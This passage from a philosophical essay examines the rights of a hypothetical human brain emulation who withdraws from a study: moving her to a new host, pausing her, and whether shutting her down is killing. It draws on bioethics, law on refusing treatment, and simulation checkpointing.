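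Ordinary hardware causes difficulties as well. One human-scale model that Zanichelli and colleagues cite ran on 14,000 graphics processors. A new host might own that many and still run Mara slowly if the links between them were poor. If her state filled two petabytes, copying it over a ten-gigabit-per-second connection would take more than 18 days. Engineers could copy the wiring, which changes slowly, while she was running, and then stop her briefly to send the rest.

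The new host might also change the model to save money. It could store each number less precisely, divide each neuron into fewer parts, or advance the simulation in larger time steps. Doubling the step roughly halves the computing. But according to Zanichelli and colleagues, one common neuron model can behave differently when the step changes, even with the same equations. Nobody knows how much detail a faithful emulation needs, so a host could honestly believe that its cheaper version of Mara was as good as the original. She would want evidence of that before agreeing to the change.

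### Testing someone who has refused tests

Linssen and Koene define fidelity as how closely an emulation corresponds to the person whose brain was scanned. They propose measuring it by comparing the simulated network's activity with a brain's, for example how often neurons fire and which ones fire together. They would also use psychological tests of attention, language, movement and memory, including memory of events in the person's life. The emulation's results should match the person's, so an emulation of someone with dyslexia should have trouble reading.

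After the move, Mara should be compared with herself just before it rather than with her donor, who is dead and from whom she has diverged during two years of her own life. This comparison is also easier, because engineers can measure her on the old machines until the last minute. The laboratory should give her a copy of its two years of recordings and test results, which may be the best existing description of how she worked before the move.

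An exact match is too strict a requirement, because small discrepancies in a simulation grow. If two machines round numbers slightly differently, Mara's activity on one will soon differ from what it would have been on the other, even though neither is faulty. Sandberg and Bostrom suggested tolerating differences smaller than the variation a brain shows when it repeats the same trial. Current tests are far from being able to apply that standard to a person. In ZAPBench, which Zanichelli and colleagues count among the field's most advanced benchmarks, a model is given ten seconds of activity from a larval zebrafish's brain and predicts the next 30 seconds for more than 70,000 neurons. A good score on a similar benchmark would not show that Mara still loved her brother. Linssen and Koene acknowledge that researchers have no standard set of tests and no agreed passing scores, and that even a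 comprehensive set would be "necessary, but not sufficient".

Several of the tests they describe also closely resemble the study Mara has just left. In one, a person watches a series of letters and responds whenever the current letter matches the one a certain number of steps back. Mara may be sick of such tasks, but she has refused only to take part in a study. A patient who refuses to give blood for research may still let her own doctor take some. Nobody should assume that Mara will refuse fidelity tests, or that she agreed to them by agreeing to move.

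If she agrees to the tests, the new host or a tester she chooses should run them, and her former researchers should not take part. She should receive the results and decide who else sees them. Moving a human emulation between machines would itself be a remarkable experiment, and many people would want the data. They would need her separate consent, and her move must not depend on her giving it.

If Mara says no, engineers can still run small networks, far too small to be a person, on both systems and compare the results. They could learn much more by starting a copy of Mara on the new machines, replaying a recorded hour and checking whether the copy's activity matched the original. But the copy would have her own right to refuse, so this would not be a routine check even with Mara's permission, and Mara's refusal should rule it out.

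Mara is a competent adult and may move without any tests. If she does, the new host could fairly ask her to accept the risk of faults that tests would have caught, but not the risk of its own later carelessness. Linssen and Koene want the law to make clear who is liable when an emulation has defects from the start or is damaged by running for a long time at too low a fidelity. Such gradual damage would not show up on the first afternoon, so even if Mara passes every test, she should be able to ask for more later.

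The Mara who arrives would also judge the result with the same faculties that the move might have damaged, so she might feel perfectly well and be wrong. Before she goes, Mara could write down which failures should make the engineers restore the state she left in. She would be wise to limit these instructions to the first hour or so, because after that the Mara who has arrived will be a person with a life of her own, and she may not want to give it up to follow instructions written before the move.

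### How continued running can go wrong

Suppose Mara stays where she is. After six months, the alarm records show how often her brain activity became unstable while she slept, and one of her former researchers realises that these records would answer a question from the study. He hasn't tested her or asked her anything. Under American guidance, researchers should not obtain further information about her for the study, but once the records exist, he can easily persuade himself that he is only looking into her safety. Deleting the records after a few days would protect her more reliably than a rule about his motives.

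Conversations with Mara raise a similar difficulty. Zhao and Lin recommend asking implant users open-ended questions about what living with the device is like. They say the purpose is not to satisfy researchers' curiosity, and the answers do help to show whether removing the device would harm the person. But researchers would also be strongly tempted to use notes from such conversations with the first human emulation. Someone outside the study should therefore talk to Mara, and the notes should be as confidential as a medical record. The researchers should still tell Mara if they discover a fault in another emulation that she might share.

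Repairs are harder to separate from the study, because the engineer who best understands Mara's memory code may also be one of its investigators. Keeping the engineer out would protect Mara's privacy but might end Mara's life. Mara could instead admit the engineer for a single repair, with a colleague watching and a record of every file the engineer opened. The engineer would save Mara's state first and explain any change that might affect her.

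That arrangement works only while the engineer is available. Zhao and Lin note that implants can lose technical support when a manufacturer closes or a research team disbands. The laboratory should deposit its source code and instructions with an outside organization while the people who wrote them can still explain them. Under the list of rights in Gizmodo, emulations would have full access to their own source code, which would help Mara mainly because she could show it to somebody who could read it.

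A laboratory could also keep Mara running but too slowly to hold a conversation. At a tenth of normal speed, she would need 50 seconds to say a five-second sentence. Sandberg raised the question of "time-rate rights", meaning a right to run in real time in order to interact with people outside the computer. A laboratory does not penalise Mara by leaving her at the speed she has always had, even if that is slow. Slowing her down because she has withdrawn would penalise her, since she would lose most of her friends even though she kept her memories and character.

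Even at full speed she could end up alone. For two years, most of the people she spoke to were probably researchers, and they will stop visiting when the tests stop. The laboratory may also have blocked outside connections, with good reason. Linssen and Koene describe an attack in which a virus tortures an emulation until someone pays a ransom. Cutting Mara off completely would protect her from this, but it would make her life miserable and leave her unable to report mistreatment. She should be able to decide how much risk to take for company, and the laboratory should keep at least one private line open to someone outside who can act for her.

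### Whether she has really left

Even if all this goes well, the people whose study Mara left still control the building and the power supply. A critic might say that leaving changed very little beyond her status on a form.

Chomanski (2022), in *Sims and Vulnerability*, analyses this kind of dependence using a definition from the philosopher Nicholas Vrousalis. One person is vulnerable to another if she lacks something she needs to flourish, can get it only from him, and he is free to withhold it. If no one else can run Mara, she still fits this definition after she withdraws. Chomanski compares making an emulation to accepting an offer from a genie. The genie will make a child from a frozen embryo that would otherwise never have developed, but will also implant a device that lets one man alter the child's personality or kill the child by remote control. Accepting would be permissible if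 everyone could be relied on to act justly, and wrong in a world of sadists. Chomanski thinks that in the real world, whether accepting is permissible depends largely on what keeps people from abusing such power.

The critic is right that Mara is still in the laboratory, but that doesn't mean she is still in the study. A miner who resigns while living in a company house no longer works for the company, though he has good reason to worry about the house. His resignation is genuine if the company can't use the house to get him back down the mine. Similarly, Mara has left the study if nobody can use her hosting to get data or cooperation from her.

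Emulations need more than goodwill to be sure they can leave a study and keep running. Sandberg proposed in 2014 that they should have strict privacy and legal protection or ownership of the hardware they run on, perhaps with encrypted simulations and tamper-resistant machines. Linssen and Koene also suggest that the law could let emulated people own their hardware as other people own their bodies. Chomanski doubts that such protections would be enough, because the people enforcing them would be no better than the people being restrained. He cites research that found child-protection investigations had no effect on children's wellbeing, and he sees little solid evidence that ethics committees protect research participants. He has more hope for competition, in which emulations would pay rival agencies for protection and leave any that treated them badly.

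Chomanski's case against ethics committees is weaker than it sounds, since it rests partly on researchers having no good way to measure whether committees work. Competition would also need enforcement, because a laboratory determined to keep Mara could refuse to hand over her saved state. But he is right that being able to go elsewhere matters. A laboratory that knows Mara can leave has less power over her, even if she never does. The laboratory should therefore prepare for a move as soon as she withdraws. With her permission, it could store a recent saved state, and the software to run it, somewhere it does not control, and ask another institution to confirm that its machines can load them without starting her.

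## Leaving the study by being paused

Mara could also leave the study by having the laboratory save her state and stop running her. She would take no more tests, the laboratory would get its processors back, and nobody would have ended her for good. Storing a saved state costs far less than running a mind, so the laboratory would probably suggest this early. Whether Mara loses anything depends on what the saved state contains and on whether anyone ever restarts her from it.

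### What the saved state must hold

Neuroscientists already save and restart simulated networks. Simulations of learning can run for a week to a month, but supercomputer centres often limit a single job to about a day. Kumbhar, Hines and colleagues (2019), in *CoreNEURON*, describe how their program saves a simulation so that a later job can continue it. The program records each neuron's voltage, the strength of each connection, and the signals that have not yet been delivered. Signals reach other neurons after various delays, so many are on their way at any instant, and they would never arrive if the record omitted them.

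Li (2026), in *A Unified Intermediate Representation and Execution Architecture*, describes a newer simulator that saves more items, including the simulation's clock, when each neuron that has just fired can fire again, and traces of recent activity that determine how a connection will strengthen or weaken. Without those traces, Mara might lose whatever she was learning when she was paused. The simulator also saves its place in the stream of random numbers that supplies the network's noise. This matters less to Mara, because with different random numbers she would have slightly different thoughts but still be herself.

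The engineers also need to save Mara's simulated body and surroundings, including any hormones in her model. Zanichelli and colleagues list glial cells, hormones and the diffusion of signalling molecules among the details that a faithful emulation might need. The engineers can pause Mara without settling which of these matter, because they only have to copy every quantity her program uses, whether or not those are the right quantities for reproducing her donor.

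Large simulations can avoid much of this storage, but Mara's can't. *CerebroSim* (2026) describes a simulator for networks of 100 trillion synapses that does not keep its fixed connections in memory. Whenever a neuron fires, the program regenerates that neuron's connections from a random-number formula that gives the same result every time. This works because the wiring is random and never changes. Mara's wiring came from one person's brain and has changed with everything she has learned since, so no formula can regenerate it.

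A record that size would be spread over many machines. *Distributed Compressed Sparse Row Format for Spiking Neural Network Simulation* (Wang, 2023) proposes a common file format in which each processor saves its own part of the network largely independently. A common format would help whoever had to restart Mara decades later on different equipment. But losing one part would mean losing a piece of her brain, and nobody has yet tested saving and restarting on anything like a person. Li's simulator ran a network of about four million neurons, but the tests that saved and restarted a network in the middle of learning used small networks.

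The timing of the save matters too. The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel, in *Backup and Death for Humanlike AI*, imagines an artificial person called Shriya who is destroyed in a parachuting accident and restored from a backup. He thinks her loss is a matter of degree. Losing five months might be like amnesia, while being restored from a backup made at age five would be much more like death. A planned pause can avoid the loss if the engineers save Mara at the moment she stops. If they restored her from last week's backup instead, she would wake up believing she was still in the study.

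### Whether a pause harms her

Surgeons have already briefly paused some patients' brain activity. *Killed by Bad Philosophy*, an essay on the fear that such a pause must kill, mentions hundreds of reports of patients who lived high-functioning lives afterwards. Nagel (1970), in *Death*, thought even someone frozen for three hundred years could experience the interval as "nothing more than a sharp discontinuity".

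If Mara feels nothing during a pause, perhaps nothing bad happens to her. This is close to Epicurus's argument about death. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Death* (2002) reconstructs it, only experiences are good or bad in themselves, other things are good or bad only through the experiences they cause, and being dead causes none. On this view, an hour's pause is harmless. A ten-year pause is also harmless while it lasts, but Mara may wake to find that her brother has died, and her grief would count against it. If nobody ever wakes her, she never grieves, so the view implies that the endless pause is better for her than the one that ends, which is very hard to believe. *Death* also gives a simpler counterexample, in which someone who lies unconscious through a joyous occasion has missed something good, even if he never suffers for it.

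The usual alternative is the deprivation view, on which an event harms a person if it makes her life as a whole worse than it would otherwise have been. Nagel held a version of this view, but he did not think suspension was a misfortune in itself. He wrote that it would be inappropriate to pity people who were frozen if their conscious lives were not shortened. He was considering the amount of life, and Mara might have as many years after the pause as she would have had without it, but they would be different years. She would lose nothing in an hour's pause unless her brother died during it. After ten years, her friends would have got used to her absence, somebody else would be doing her job, and her brother, who was 70 when the pause began, would be 80 or dead.

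How much the ten-year pause harmed her also depends on what would have happened otherwise. If the laboratory could have kept her running, the pause deprived her of a decade with the people she knew. If the laboratory would otherwise have ended her, the pause made the rest of her life possible. If the alternative was ten lonely years on a slow machine, the pause might even have spared her those years, as an anaesthetic spares a patient the experience of surgery.

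*The Death Conundrum*, a chapter in a book on the ethics of cryonics, considers another reason death might be bad, which is that it frustrates people's desires. By this reasoning, the timing and length of a pause matter. A ten-year pause would frustrate Mara's wish to see her niece grow up, though she could still learn Portuguese afterwards, as she also wants to do.

If the pause has no fixed end, the harm to Mara depends on whether anyone restarts her. Nagel observed that almost everyone would be indifferent between dying immediately and falling into a coma, then dying twenty years later without waking. Similarly, if nobody ever restarts Mara, she loses the same things she would have lost if the laboratory had ended her existence on the first day of the pause. This is the best argument for a third position, that a pause nobody intends to end is death in practice.

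It is less clear that she would be dead. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests that frozen embryos and dried-out water bears (microscopic animals that revive when wetted) are alive because they are still viable, even though nothing is happening in them. By that standard, Mara survives for as long as her record is intact and could be run. But the encyclopedia also describes a hypothetical machine that takes a person apart, stores his atoms and later reassembles them. He would not be alive while his atoms were in storage, and perhaps the reassembled man would not be him. Mara's saved state resembles the embryo because all the information is in place, but like the stored atoms, it can do nothing without a machine, in her case a computer that somebody has to supply.

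We can leave that question open and still reject the word "death", because it suggests that nobody has anything left to do for Mara. Whoever holds an intact record can still restart her, and so still has duties to her. Her operators' intentions are also an unreliable test. If they stopped her meaning never to restart her, and a night technician restarted her an hour later, she would have lost an hour. If they sincerely promised to restart her in ten years and then went bankrupt, their intentions would not help her. The third position is right that an endless pause can be as bad for her as death. McClure doubts the "annihilation" account, on which dying is bad because it destroys the person. Mara's case gives another reason to doubt it, since a perfect record that nobody ever ran would be of no use to her.

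### The chance of ever resuming

A simple model shows how quickly an open-ended pause can become as bad as death. Suppose a paused emulation has a constant annual rate r of being restarted and a constant annual rate h of having her record permanently lost through fire, decay, deletion or a missing key. She runs again only if the restart comes before the loss.

Imagine a thousand emulations in storage, with r at 2% and h at 1%. In the first year about 20 resume and 10 are lost. The next year the same rates apply to the 970 who remain, so there are again two restarts for every loss, and so on until nobody is left. Two-thirds of them eventually resume. More formally, the chance of still being in storage after t years is e^(−(r+h)t). Multiplying this by r and adding it up over all future years gives

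chance of ever resuming = r / (r + h).

With r = 2% and h = 1%, the chance that Mara is ever restarted is 2/3, or about 67%. If r falls to 0.1%, the chance is 0.1/1.1, or about 9%. Her record is equally safe in both cases, and her prospects are worse in the second only because people are less likely to restart her. Most of those who do resume wait more than ten years, so the chance of resuming within ten years is about 17% in the first case and 1% in the second.

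People can arrange a restart, unlike a random event such as a fire, so assuming a constant rate can be misleading. If a custodian were certain to restart Mara on the tenth anniversary of her pause, she would face a 1% annual risk of loss for only ten years. Her chance of being restarted would be about 90%, compared with 67% if somebody might restart her at any time.

Without such an arrangement, the restart rate will probably fall as the people who knew her die and her software becomes obsolete. Suppose it starts at 2% a year and shrinks by about 5% each year. Even if nothing could destroy the record, the chance of anyone restarting her would be only about 33%. If the record also had a 1% chance of being lost each year, that would fall to about 28%. The two rates are also connected, because if the laboratory goes bankrupt, she loses both the people who would have restarted her and the people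 looking after the disks. Keeping extra copies in other buildings protects against fire but does little if everyone loses interest.

Nobody knows either rate for an emulation, and using an average guess for r overstates the chance of a restart. If r is equally likely to be 2% or 0.1%, Mara's chance is the average of 67% and 9%, which is 38%, but putting the average rate of 1.05% into the formula gives 51%. The model also counts any restart as a success, including one by a thief.

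### What happened to frozen bodies and embryos

Cryonics, the freezing of people after legal death in the hope of reviving them later, is the nearest thing to a long pause that anyone has tried. Nobody knows whether it preserves the person. *Defining Death*, an essay on brain preservation, says that no technology exists for long-term suspended animation, a long pause that people already know how to reverse. The practitioners whom McKenzie and colleagues surveyed thought that reversible preservation of a whole mammal was most likely decades away. They considered inadequate preservation, even under ideal conditions, one of the most likely reasons present methods might fail. Mara is much better off in this respect, since her engineers could test a pause by stopping her for a minute, if she agreed. The practitioners thought emulation was the revival method most likely to be developed first, so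 some people have been frozen in the hope of becoming emulations like Mara.

The paused participant's social position is more like that of cryonics patients. The philosopher Daniel Story thinks it very unlikely that the technology to revive frozen people will arrive within the lifespan of anyone now practising cryonics. Strangers would have to revive them, in a world that might have changed greatly, and until then somebody has to keep topping up the liquid nitrogen. In the 1970s Robert Nelson's Cryonics Society of California kept bodies in a vault at a cemetery in Chatsworth. Relatives stopped paying, Nelson ran short of money, and nine bodies thawed. Nelson's group had frozen James Bedford in 1967 with the same technology, but he was not among the nine because his family had taken charge of him and moved him from one keeper to another. Later cryonics organizations have tried to prevent such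 failures by collecting the money in advance.

Embryo storage is technically reliable, but here too sponsors lose touch. Couples finish having children, separate, move house or stop answering letters. In August 1996 British clinics destroyed about 3,300 frozen embryos that had reached a five-year legal limit without anyone asking to keep them longer. British law now allows storage for up to 55 years, but people must renew their consent every ten years. If they don't, the clinic must eventually remove the embryos. In the United States many clinics keep unclaimed embryos indefinitely for fear of discarding one whose parents might come back.

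Destroying unclaimed embryos is defensible if one thinks that an embryo has never had a life or wishes of its own, so that only its parents' wishes matter. Many people reject that view of embryos, and it doesn't fit Mara, who had a life and plans for more of it. Her sponsor's silence is not evidence of what she wants. The American practice is safer for her but leaves her in storage with a low restart rate, which, based on the model, seems to be little improvement. If the people responsible for Mara stop answering letters, the custodian should start her and ask what she wants.

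### What would make a pause acceptable

A pause can be an acceptable way for Mara, a brain emulation, to leave the study if she chooses it when she could also keep running. Without that option, her agreement shows only that she prefers a pause to being ended. Her consent also has to last longer than most, because she can't change her mind while paused, whereas an ordinary participant who regrets withdrawing can telephone the laboratory the next day.

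For that reason, every pause needs a maximum length. When the pause ends, the custodian should run her for at least a day, tell her what has happened in the world, and ask whether she wants to keep running or pause again. Under British law, the people who created an embryo are asked to renew their consent. Mara has the great advantage that she can be asked herself. Ten years seems too long for a first pause, when nobody has experience of coming back from one. A year would be more sensible, and she could choose longer pauses later.

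She may also want to come back early. She could ask the custodian to restart her on 1 March in five years' time, or within a week of her brother becoming seriously ill or a named institution offering to host her. Each condition needs someone to check it and a date for the check. "When funding allows" is a poor condition because nobody has to check whether it has been met, and funding can always seem insufficient.

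The laboratory should not be that custodian, because it would save money by neglecting her and some of its researchers would still like to finish the study. Bostrom and Shulman recommend preserving the full state of the most advanced AI systems when their operators terminate them, so that people in the future could revive them and give them better lives. But they also warn that digital minds could be copied, imprisoned or mistreated invisibly inside a computer, and that stealing such software could amount to kidnapping. Storing Mara protects her only if her custodians would never do these things and could stop others from doing them.

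The custodian also has to show that the record is intact. Engineers can do this with a hash, a short code calculated from a file. The code changes if anyone alters even one digit of the file. Mara could leave the hash with her lawyer and her brother, and the custodian could recalculate it every year. A matching hash shows that the file is the same, but, as Li notes of simulation models, it doesn't establish that the contents are correct. The custodian would also have to check from time to time, as before a move, that a working machine can load her.

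Proving that nobody has used the record is harder, because copying a file leaves it unchanged. Kumbhar and colleagues say an advantage of their program is that researchers can save a network once and then launch many simulations from it, with different stimuli or random numbers. Somebody could run Mara this way over a weekend and put the file back with its hash intact. Encryption with divided keys, and equipment that logs every attempt to open the file, would make this difficult but not impossible, and the laboratory should tell her so before she agrees.

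How wrong it is to delete the record depends on whether other copies exist. Schwitzgebel says that a villain who deletes Shriya's backup wrongs her by putting her at risk, even if she never needs the backup, though Schwitzgebel is unsure how seriously. The same reasoning applies to deleting one of several copies of Mara. Deleting the last copy during a pause is far worse because it leaves her no way to continue, and the law should treat it as killing her.

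### Pausing her during a dispute

Suppose Mara withdraws and the laboratory says it can't afford to keep running her. Her lawyer disagrees, and a court can hear the case in three weeks. The laboratory proposes to pause her until then. A three-week pause would take little from her on any of the three views, and it would keep every later outcome possible. If the real alternative is turning the machines off tonight, the laboratory should pause her.

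Pausing Mara during the dispute would prevent her from arguing her side, while the laboratory could still argue its own. Courts sometimes freeze a bank account while two people fight over the money, but the owner can still talk to her lawyer and give evidence. Mara could do neither. If the laboratory claimed on the second day that she had agreed to stay for five years, nobody could ask her about it. A representative could speak for her, but only from instructions she gave before she knew what the laboratory would say.

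Pausing Mara would also give the laboratory less reason to settle the dispute quickly. Every week of argument costs it money while she is running, but not once she is paused, so a pause of three weeks can easily become three years. Other emulations there would risk the same treatment if they complained about the laboratory, so they might keep quiet.

The laboratory should keep the emulation running during a dispute unless she prefers a pause. If it is short of computing capacity, it could offer to run her more slowly, which would be unpleasant but would leave her able to complain. It could also suspend the study and use its machines to run her.

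Engineers may have to pause her without asking, for example if a cooling system fails or a fault is causing her pain. They should tell her lawyer at once and restart her as soon as it is safe, within hours or days. If the repair takes longer, someone outside the laboratory should have to approve each extension. No court should make a final decision about her existence until she has been running long enough to read the case against her and answer it.

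## Leaving the study by being ended

To end Mara, the laboratory would have to stop her and leave no record from which anyone could restart her. She might ask for this, or she might ask only to stop taking tests, in which case the laboratory might still switch her off. "I want to leave" could mean either request, so staff should ask her which she means and assume that she wants to live until she answers.

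### Whether an unwanted shutdown is killing

Suppose Mara wants to live, but the laboratory switches her off and keeps no saved state. In *Ethics of brain emulations*, Sandberg (2014) proposed judging the treatment of virtual animals by analogy with real ones. Live Science quotes him as saying that pinching an emulated mouse's tail involves the same cruel impulse as pinching a real one's. He reasoned similarly about people. BioEdge's *Great suffering software!* quotes him as writing that if we may not pull the plug on a biological human, we may not pull it on the emulation either. Mara's biological counterpart would be a woman on a ventilator who wants to live and has refused a research biopsy, and no hospital may switch off her ventilator for refusing.

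The laboratory could answer that hospitals sometimes switch off ventilators, and that doctors don't usually call it killing. *Two Ways to Kill a Patient* (Bronner, 2018) describes the "Standard View", on which a doctor who withdraws life-sustaining treatment allows the patient to die. Common-sense morality holds that killing is harder to justify than letting die, so the laboratory would prefer to say that it only stopped helping.

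McMahan (1993), in *Killing, letting die, and withdrawing aid*, examined when removing someone's life support counts as letting die. In one example, a man jumps from a burning building and a firefighter puts a net underneath. An enemy who pulls the net away kills the man, but if the firefighter moves it to catch other people, he lets the man die. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doing vs. Allowing Harm*, McMahan holds that someone who removes protection merely allows the harm if he provided the protection himself and it either needs more from him to continue or has not yet started working.

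The enemy's malice might be distorting our judgement here, so Woollard, in *The Doctrine of Doing and Allowing I*, imagined a man who moves a net to save his wife. His motive is the same whoever owns the net, but he seems to let the jumper die if the net is his own and to kill the jumper if it is the jumper's.

Mara's laboratory provided her computers, which need a constant supply of electricity. On McMahan's account, the laboratory therefore lets her die if it cuts the power. But if her brother had bought the machines, or if the funder wanted to keep paying, the laboratory would be removing someone else's aid by cutting the power, and so would kill her.

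Persson and Savulescu (2005), in *McMahan on the Withdrawal of Life-Prolonging Aid*, objected that a description McMahan meant to be neutral contained a moral judgement. McMahan had written that aid still counts as continuing, even if nobody has to do anything more, as long as it uses resources that "properly belong to the Provider". Those are the resources a provider is entitled to take back, so Persson and Savulescu suspected that McMahan was calling some withdrawals "letting die" because they were permissible.

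Under another proposed test, roughly, you let something happen if it would also have happened had you made no decision. A mother who doesn't feed her baby lets it die, because it would also have starved if she had been unconscious. If the laboratory's director fainted on the way to the switch, Mara, the emulation, would still be running that evening, so switching her off causes her death. If a power supply failed and the director decided not to replace it, he would be letting her die.

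Persson and Savulescu would not call every withdrawal a killing. They say that a doctor who removes a patient's life support causes the death, but the disease kills the patient. Mara, however, has no disease. *Killing and Allowing to Die*, a philosophy dissertation, distinguishes creating a new lethal condition from removing a treatment that was holding back an existing one. The laboratory could argue that Mara's existing condition is her inability to think without a computer. But the same reasoning would imply that a man who pumped the air out of an astronaut's cabin was only withdrawing treatment for her inability to breathe in space.

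McMahan accepted a similar conclusion about fish. On his account, a man who removes fish he has bred from his own aquarium lets them die. Persson and Savulescu pointed out that, on this account, if a fish from the sea had slipped into the tank, he would kill that one but let the others die. The laboratory made Mara and built the only surroundings in which she can live, so she is in the position of the home-bred fish. It seems much more natural to say that the man kills all the fish, and that the laboratory kills Mara.

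Calling Mara's death "letting die" does not necessarily excuse the laboratory. Warren Quinn, who defended the distinction, thought that killing needs a stronger justification, but that an unjustified letting die can be just as bad as an unjustified killing. Christian Barry and Gerhard Øverland put removing a safety net in a separate category, arguing that people must sacrifice more to avoid it than to avoid merely allowing harm, but less than to avoid doing harm. Keeping Mara running for a few weeks while people look for another host would use some electricity and delay another project, which is not enough to justify her death on any of these accounts. The classification could matter more after decades of expense, though McMahan himself found it hard to believe that the way someone brings about a death could matter more than the death.

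The laboratory might also appeal to its ownership of the computers. Woollard's *If This Is My Body* defends the distinction between doing and allowing on the grounds that it protects what belongs to us from the actions and needs of other people. That gives the laboratory some reason to want its machines back. But owning the computers doesn't entitle it to destroy Mara's memories and character, which don't belong to it. Cutting the power would wipe them from the machines' working memory, but the laboratory could save her state first and still recover its computers.

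Two other excuses fail. The laboratory might say that the funder would have switched Mara off if the laboratory hadn't. In an example by Frances Howard-Snyder, an assassin shoots a man whom a second assassin would otherwise have shot, and nobody doubts that the first one killed him. Or the laboratory might set a timer when the study begins and do nothing when it runs out. This resembles a case in which a woman poisons a man's teapot in the morning and later has time either to warn him before he drinks or to save five strangers from drowning. Most of us would probably agree with Nathan Hanna that she must warn him. Because the laboratory set the timer, it has a stronger duty to stop it than a passer-by would.

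Courts might classify the shutdown differently from philosophers. In *Prolonging Life* (1967), the legal scholar George Fletcher argued that the law should treat turning off a respirator as an omission. On his account, a doctor's liability would then depend on the doctor's relationship with the patient, which is irrelevant if the doctor has committed an act. The rule makes sense in hospitals, where doctors' duties are well established. It could be dangerous for Mara, because a laboratory might argue that it had merely omitted to help someone who was never its patient. Her lawyer would do better to argue that the shutdown was an act, and that people who create a dependent person have duties to her in any case.

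### Destroying emulations for safety or to save resources

In *AI Alignment Versus AI Ethical Treatment*, Bradley and Saad (2025) consider an emulation called Emma, whom a company assembles from the brain scans of thousands of volunteers. Engineers adjust her repeatedly until she is coherent and safe to sell, and they routinely delete earlier versions completely. Bradley and Saad count this as the wrongful destruction of many distinct people.

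The company might plead self-defence. Bradley and Saad reply that many of the deleted Emmas were too confused to threaten anyone, and that destroying the capable ones was like assassinating innocent scientists because they might someday misuse what they knew. If an Emma were dangerous, the company would be responsible for creating her. Bradley and Saad think the company's most promising defence is that it had treated the Emmas so badly that they were better off destroyed than continuing to exist. But a company that uses this defence can't also claim to have treated them well. Mara's laboratory would face the same problem if it isolated her after she withdrew and then said that switching her off spared her from loneliness.

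Sandberg worried that if his own principle forbids ending damaged emulations, we might be left with many emulation "patients" who need significant resources, contribute nothing to the technology and have no realistic chance of a cure. The worry is serious, since a laboratory would probably make several badly flawed emulations before it made one like Mara. Gizmodo reports that he also asked whether we should end or indefinitely store emulations whose existence is not worth experiencing or who can't express their wishes.

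The principle permits some shutdowns and forbids others. In 1993 Britain's Law Lords allowed doctors to remove the feeding tube of Tony Bland, who was in a persistent vegetative state. By analogy, an independent person could decide to stop an emulation who had no prospect of recovering and could not say what she wanted. Storing her would often be better, because she would not suffer while she waited and engineers might learn to repair her. None of this is a reason to end Mara, who is well and can say that she wants to live. A laboratory that expects many failures should account for their upkeep before it makes any emulations, as it should for its duty to keep paying for Mara.

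A shortage of processors is a weaker excuse for ending an emulation than a shortage of respirators is for unplugging a patient. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a doctor who unplugs one patient from a respirator to save five others, which many people would call letting the patient die rather than killing. A laboratory that urgently needed Mara's processors for five other emulations could pause one or more of them, or run all six more slowly, without losing anybody.

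### When Mara asks to be ended

Suppose instead that Mara wants to stop existing. Law and medical ethics treat a wish to die differently depending on what the patient asks doctors to do.

A competent adult may generally refuse treatment even if she will die without it. In 2002 an English court ruled that doctors had acted unlawfully by keeping a paralysed woman, known as Ms B, on a ventilator she had refused. She moved to another hospital, where doctors switched the ventilator off. In assisted dying, by contrast, a doctor supplies or administers a lethal drug. Persson and Savulescu wrote in 2005 that active euthanasia was illegal in virtually every country except the Netherlands and Belgium. Countries including Canada, Spain and New Zealand have since legalised it, but many places still allow only the refusal of treatment.

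The United States Supreme Court distinguished refusing treatment from assisted suicide in *Vacco v. Quill* (1997), when it upheld New York's ban on assisted suicide. It reasoned that a patient who refuses treatment dies of her disease, whereas a patient who takes a lethal drug dies of the drug. It added that a doctor who withdraws treatment may intend only to respect the patient's wishes. The patient's rights also differ, because she can make other people stop treating her whether or not they like her reasons, but she has no comparable right to make anyone give her a lethal drug.

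Persson and Savulescu don't think the distinction matters much morally. They imagine a dying patient whose body has adapted so completely to a life-prolonging drug that he will die of shock if doctors withdraw it. The doctors discover that he is about to die of his disease at the same moment anyway. Persson and Savulescu say that stopping the drug would be killing him, but that it would be unreasonable to forbid it. This patient is more like Mara than Ms B is, because the withdrawal itself would cause his death.

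Mara's request partly resembles both kinds. She depends on her host to keep running her, and she can refuse to let it, as Ms B refused ventilation. But Ms B was paralysed, and Mara is a healthy person who might run for centuries. Comparing Mara's computers to her body helps protect her from an unwanted shutdown, but it also makes stopping them at her request look like a surgeon stopping a healthy heart on request, which would not be respecting a refusal of treatment. How closely a command to stop resembles each kind depends on what it requires other people to do.

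| Feature of the command | Closer to refusing treatment | Closer to assisted dying |
|---|---|---|
| How she stops | Her host stops computing her next moment | Her host runs a program that corrupts or erases her mind |
| New saved states | She refuses to let anyone make them | She lets her host make one and asks it to delete it later |
| Existing saved states | She forbids anyone to run them | Her host deletes the last one |
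| What staff may ask of her | To show that she is competent and understands the result | To satisfy further conditions, such as severe suffering |

On balance, stopping the emulation seems closer to refusing treatment, because forcing someone to go on thinking is at least as intrusive as forcing her to go on breathing. Ms B could fall asleep without her doctors' permission, but an emulation might not be able to if her host controlled her simulated body. Deleting her last saved state is closer to assisted dying, since the file needs no further treatment and would last for years if left alone.

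This could leave a laboratory with no lawful way to give Mara the ending she wanted. It could pause her when she asked, and perhaps would have to, but it might commit a crime by deleting the file from which she could return.

Mara might get around this through a series of refusals. The arrangements for continued running already give her control over her saved states. While still running, she could refuse new backups, as she might refuse a blood transfusion, and let the old ones expire as usual. If the host normally kept backups for 30 days, it would have none after a month. She could then refuse to be run, and no copy of her would remain once she was stopped.

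A court might, with some reason, dismiss this as assisted dying in stages, because the result is the same and the laboratory would know what Mara was planning. But hospital law already gives great weight to the form of a request, and treats a doctor who switches off a ventilator very differently from one who gives a lethal injection. The laboratory should ask a court to rule before it acts, as the hospital did in Tony Bland's case, and keep Mara running in the meantime unless she asks for a pause.

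### What ending her requires

Stopping Mara is the easy part technically. Her processors advance the simulation together in small steps, so engineers can halt them all at the end of the same step and clear their memory, and she should notice nothing.

They then have to find everything that could be used to start her again. This includes regular backups, the states that researchers saved before and after tests, and any copy held at another institution in case she moved. A crashed machine may also have left fragments of her in temporary files. The state that Ines was started from belongs to Ines as much as to Mara, and Ines may want to keep it as a backup. Mara can reasonably ask her to replace it with a newer one. She can't ask Ines to delete the newer one, even though it contains every memory the two women share.

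The laboratory could also start again from the original brain scan. The scan alone would produce the donor as she was that day, without the two years Mara has lived since. But if the laboratory also kept a complete record of Mara's inputs and the random numbers her simulation used, it could repeat those two years exactly and recreate Mara as she was when she stopped, even though nobody had saved that state. Engineers therefore need to destroy the starting state or enough of the input record to prevent this. Someone independent should also check that the research data the laboratory may keep could not be used to reconstruct her.

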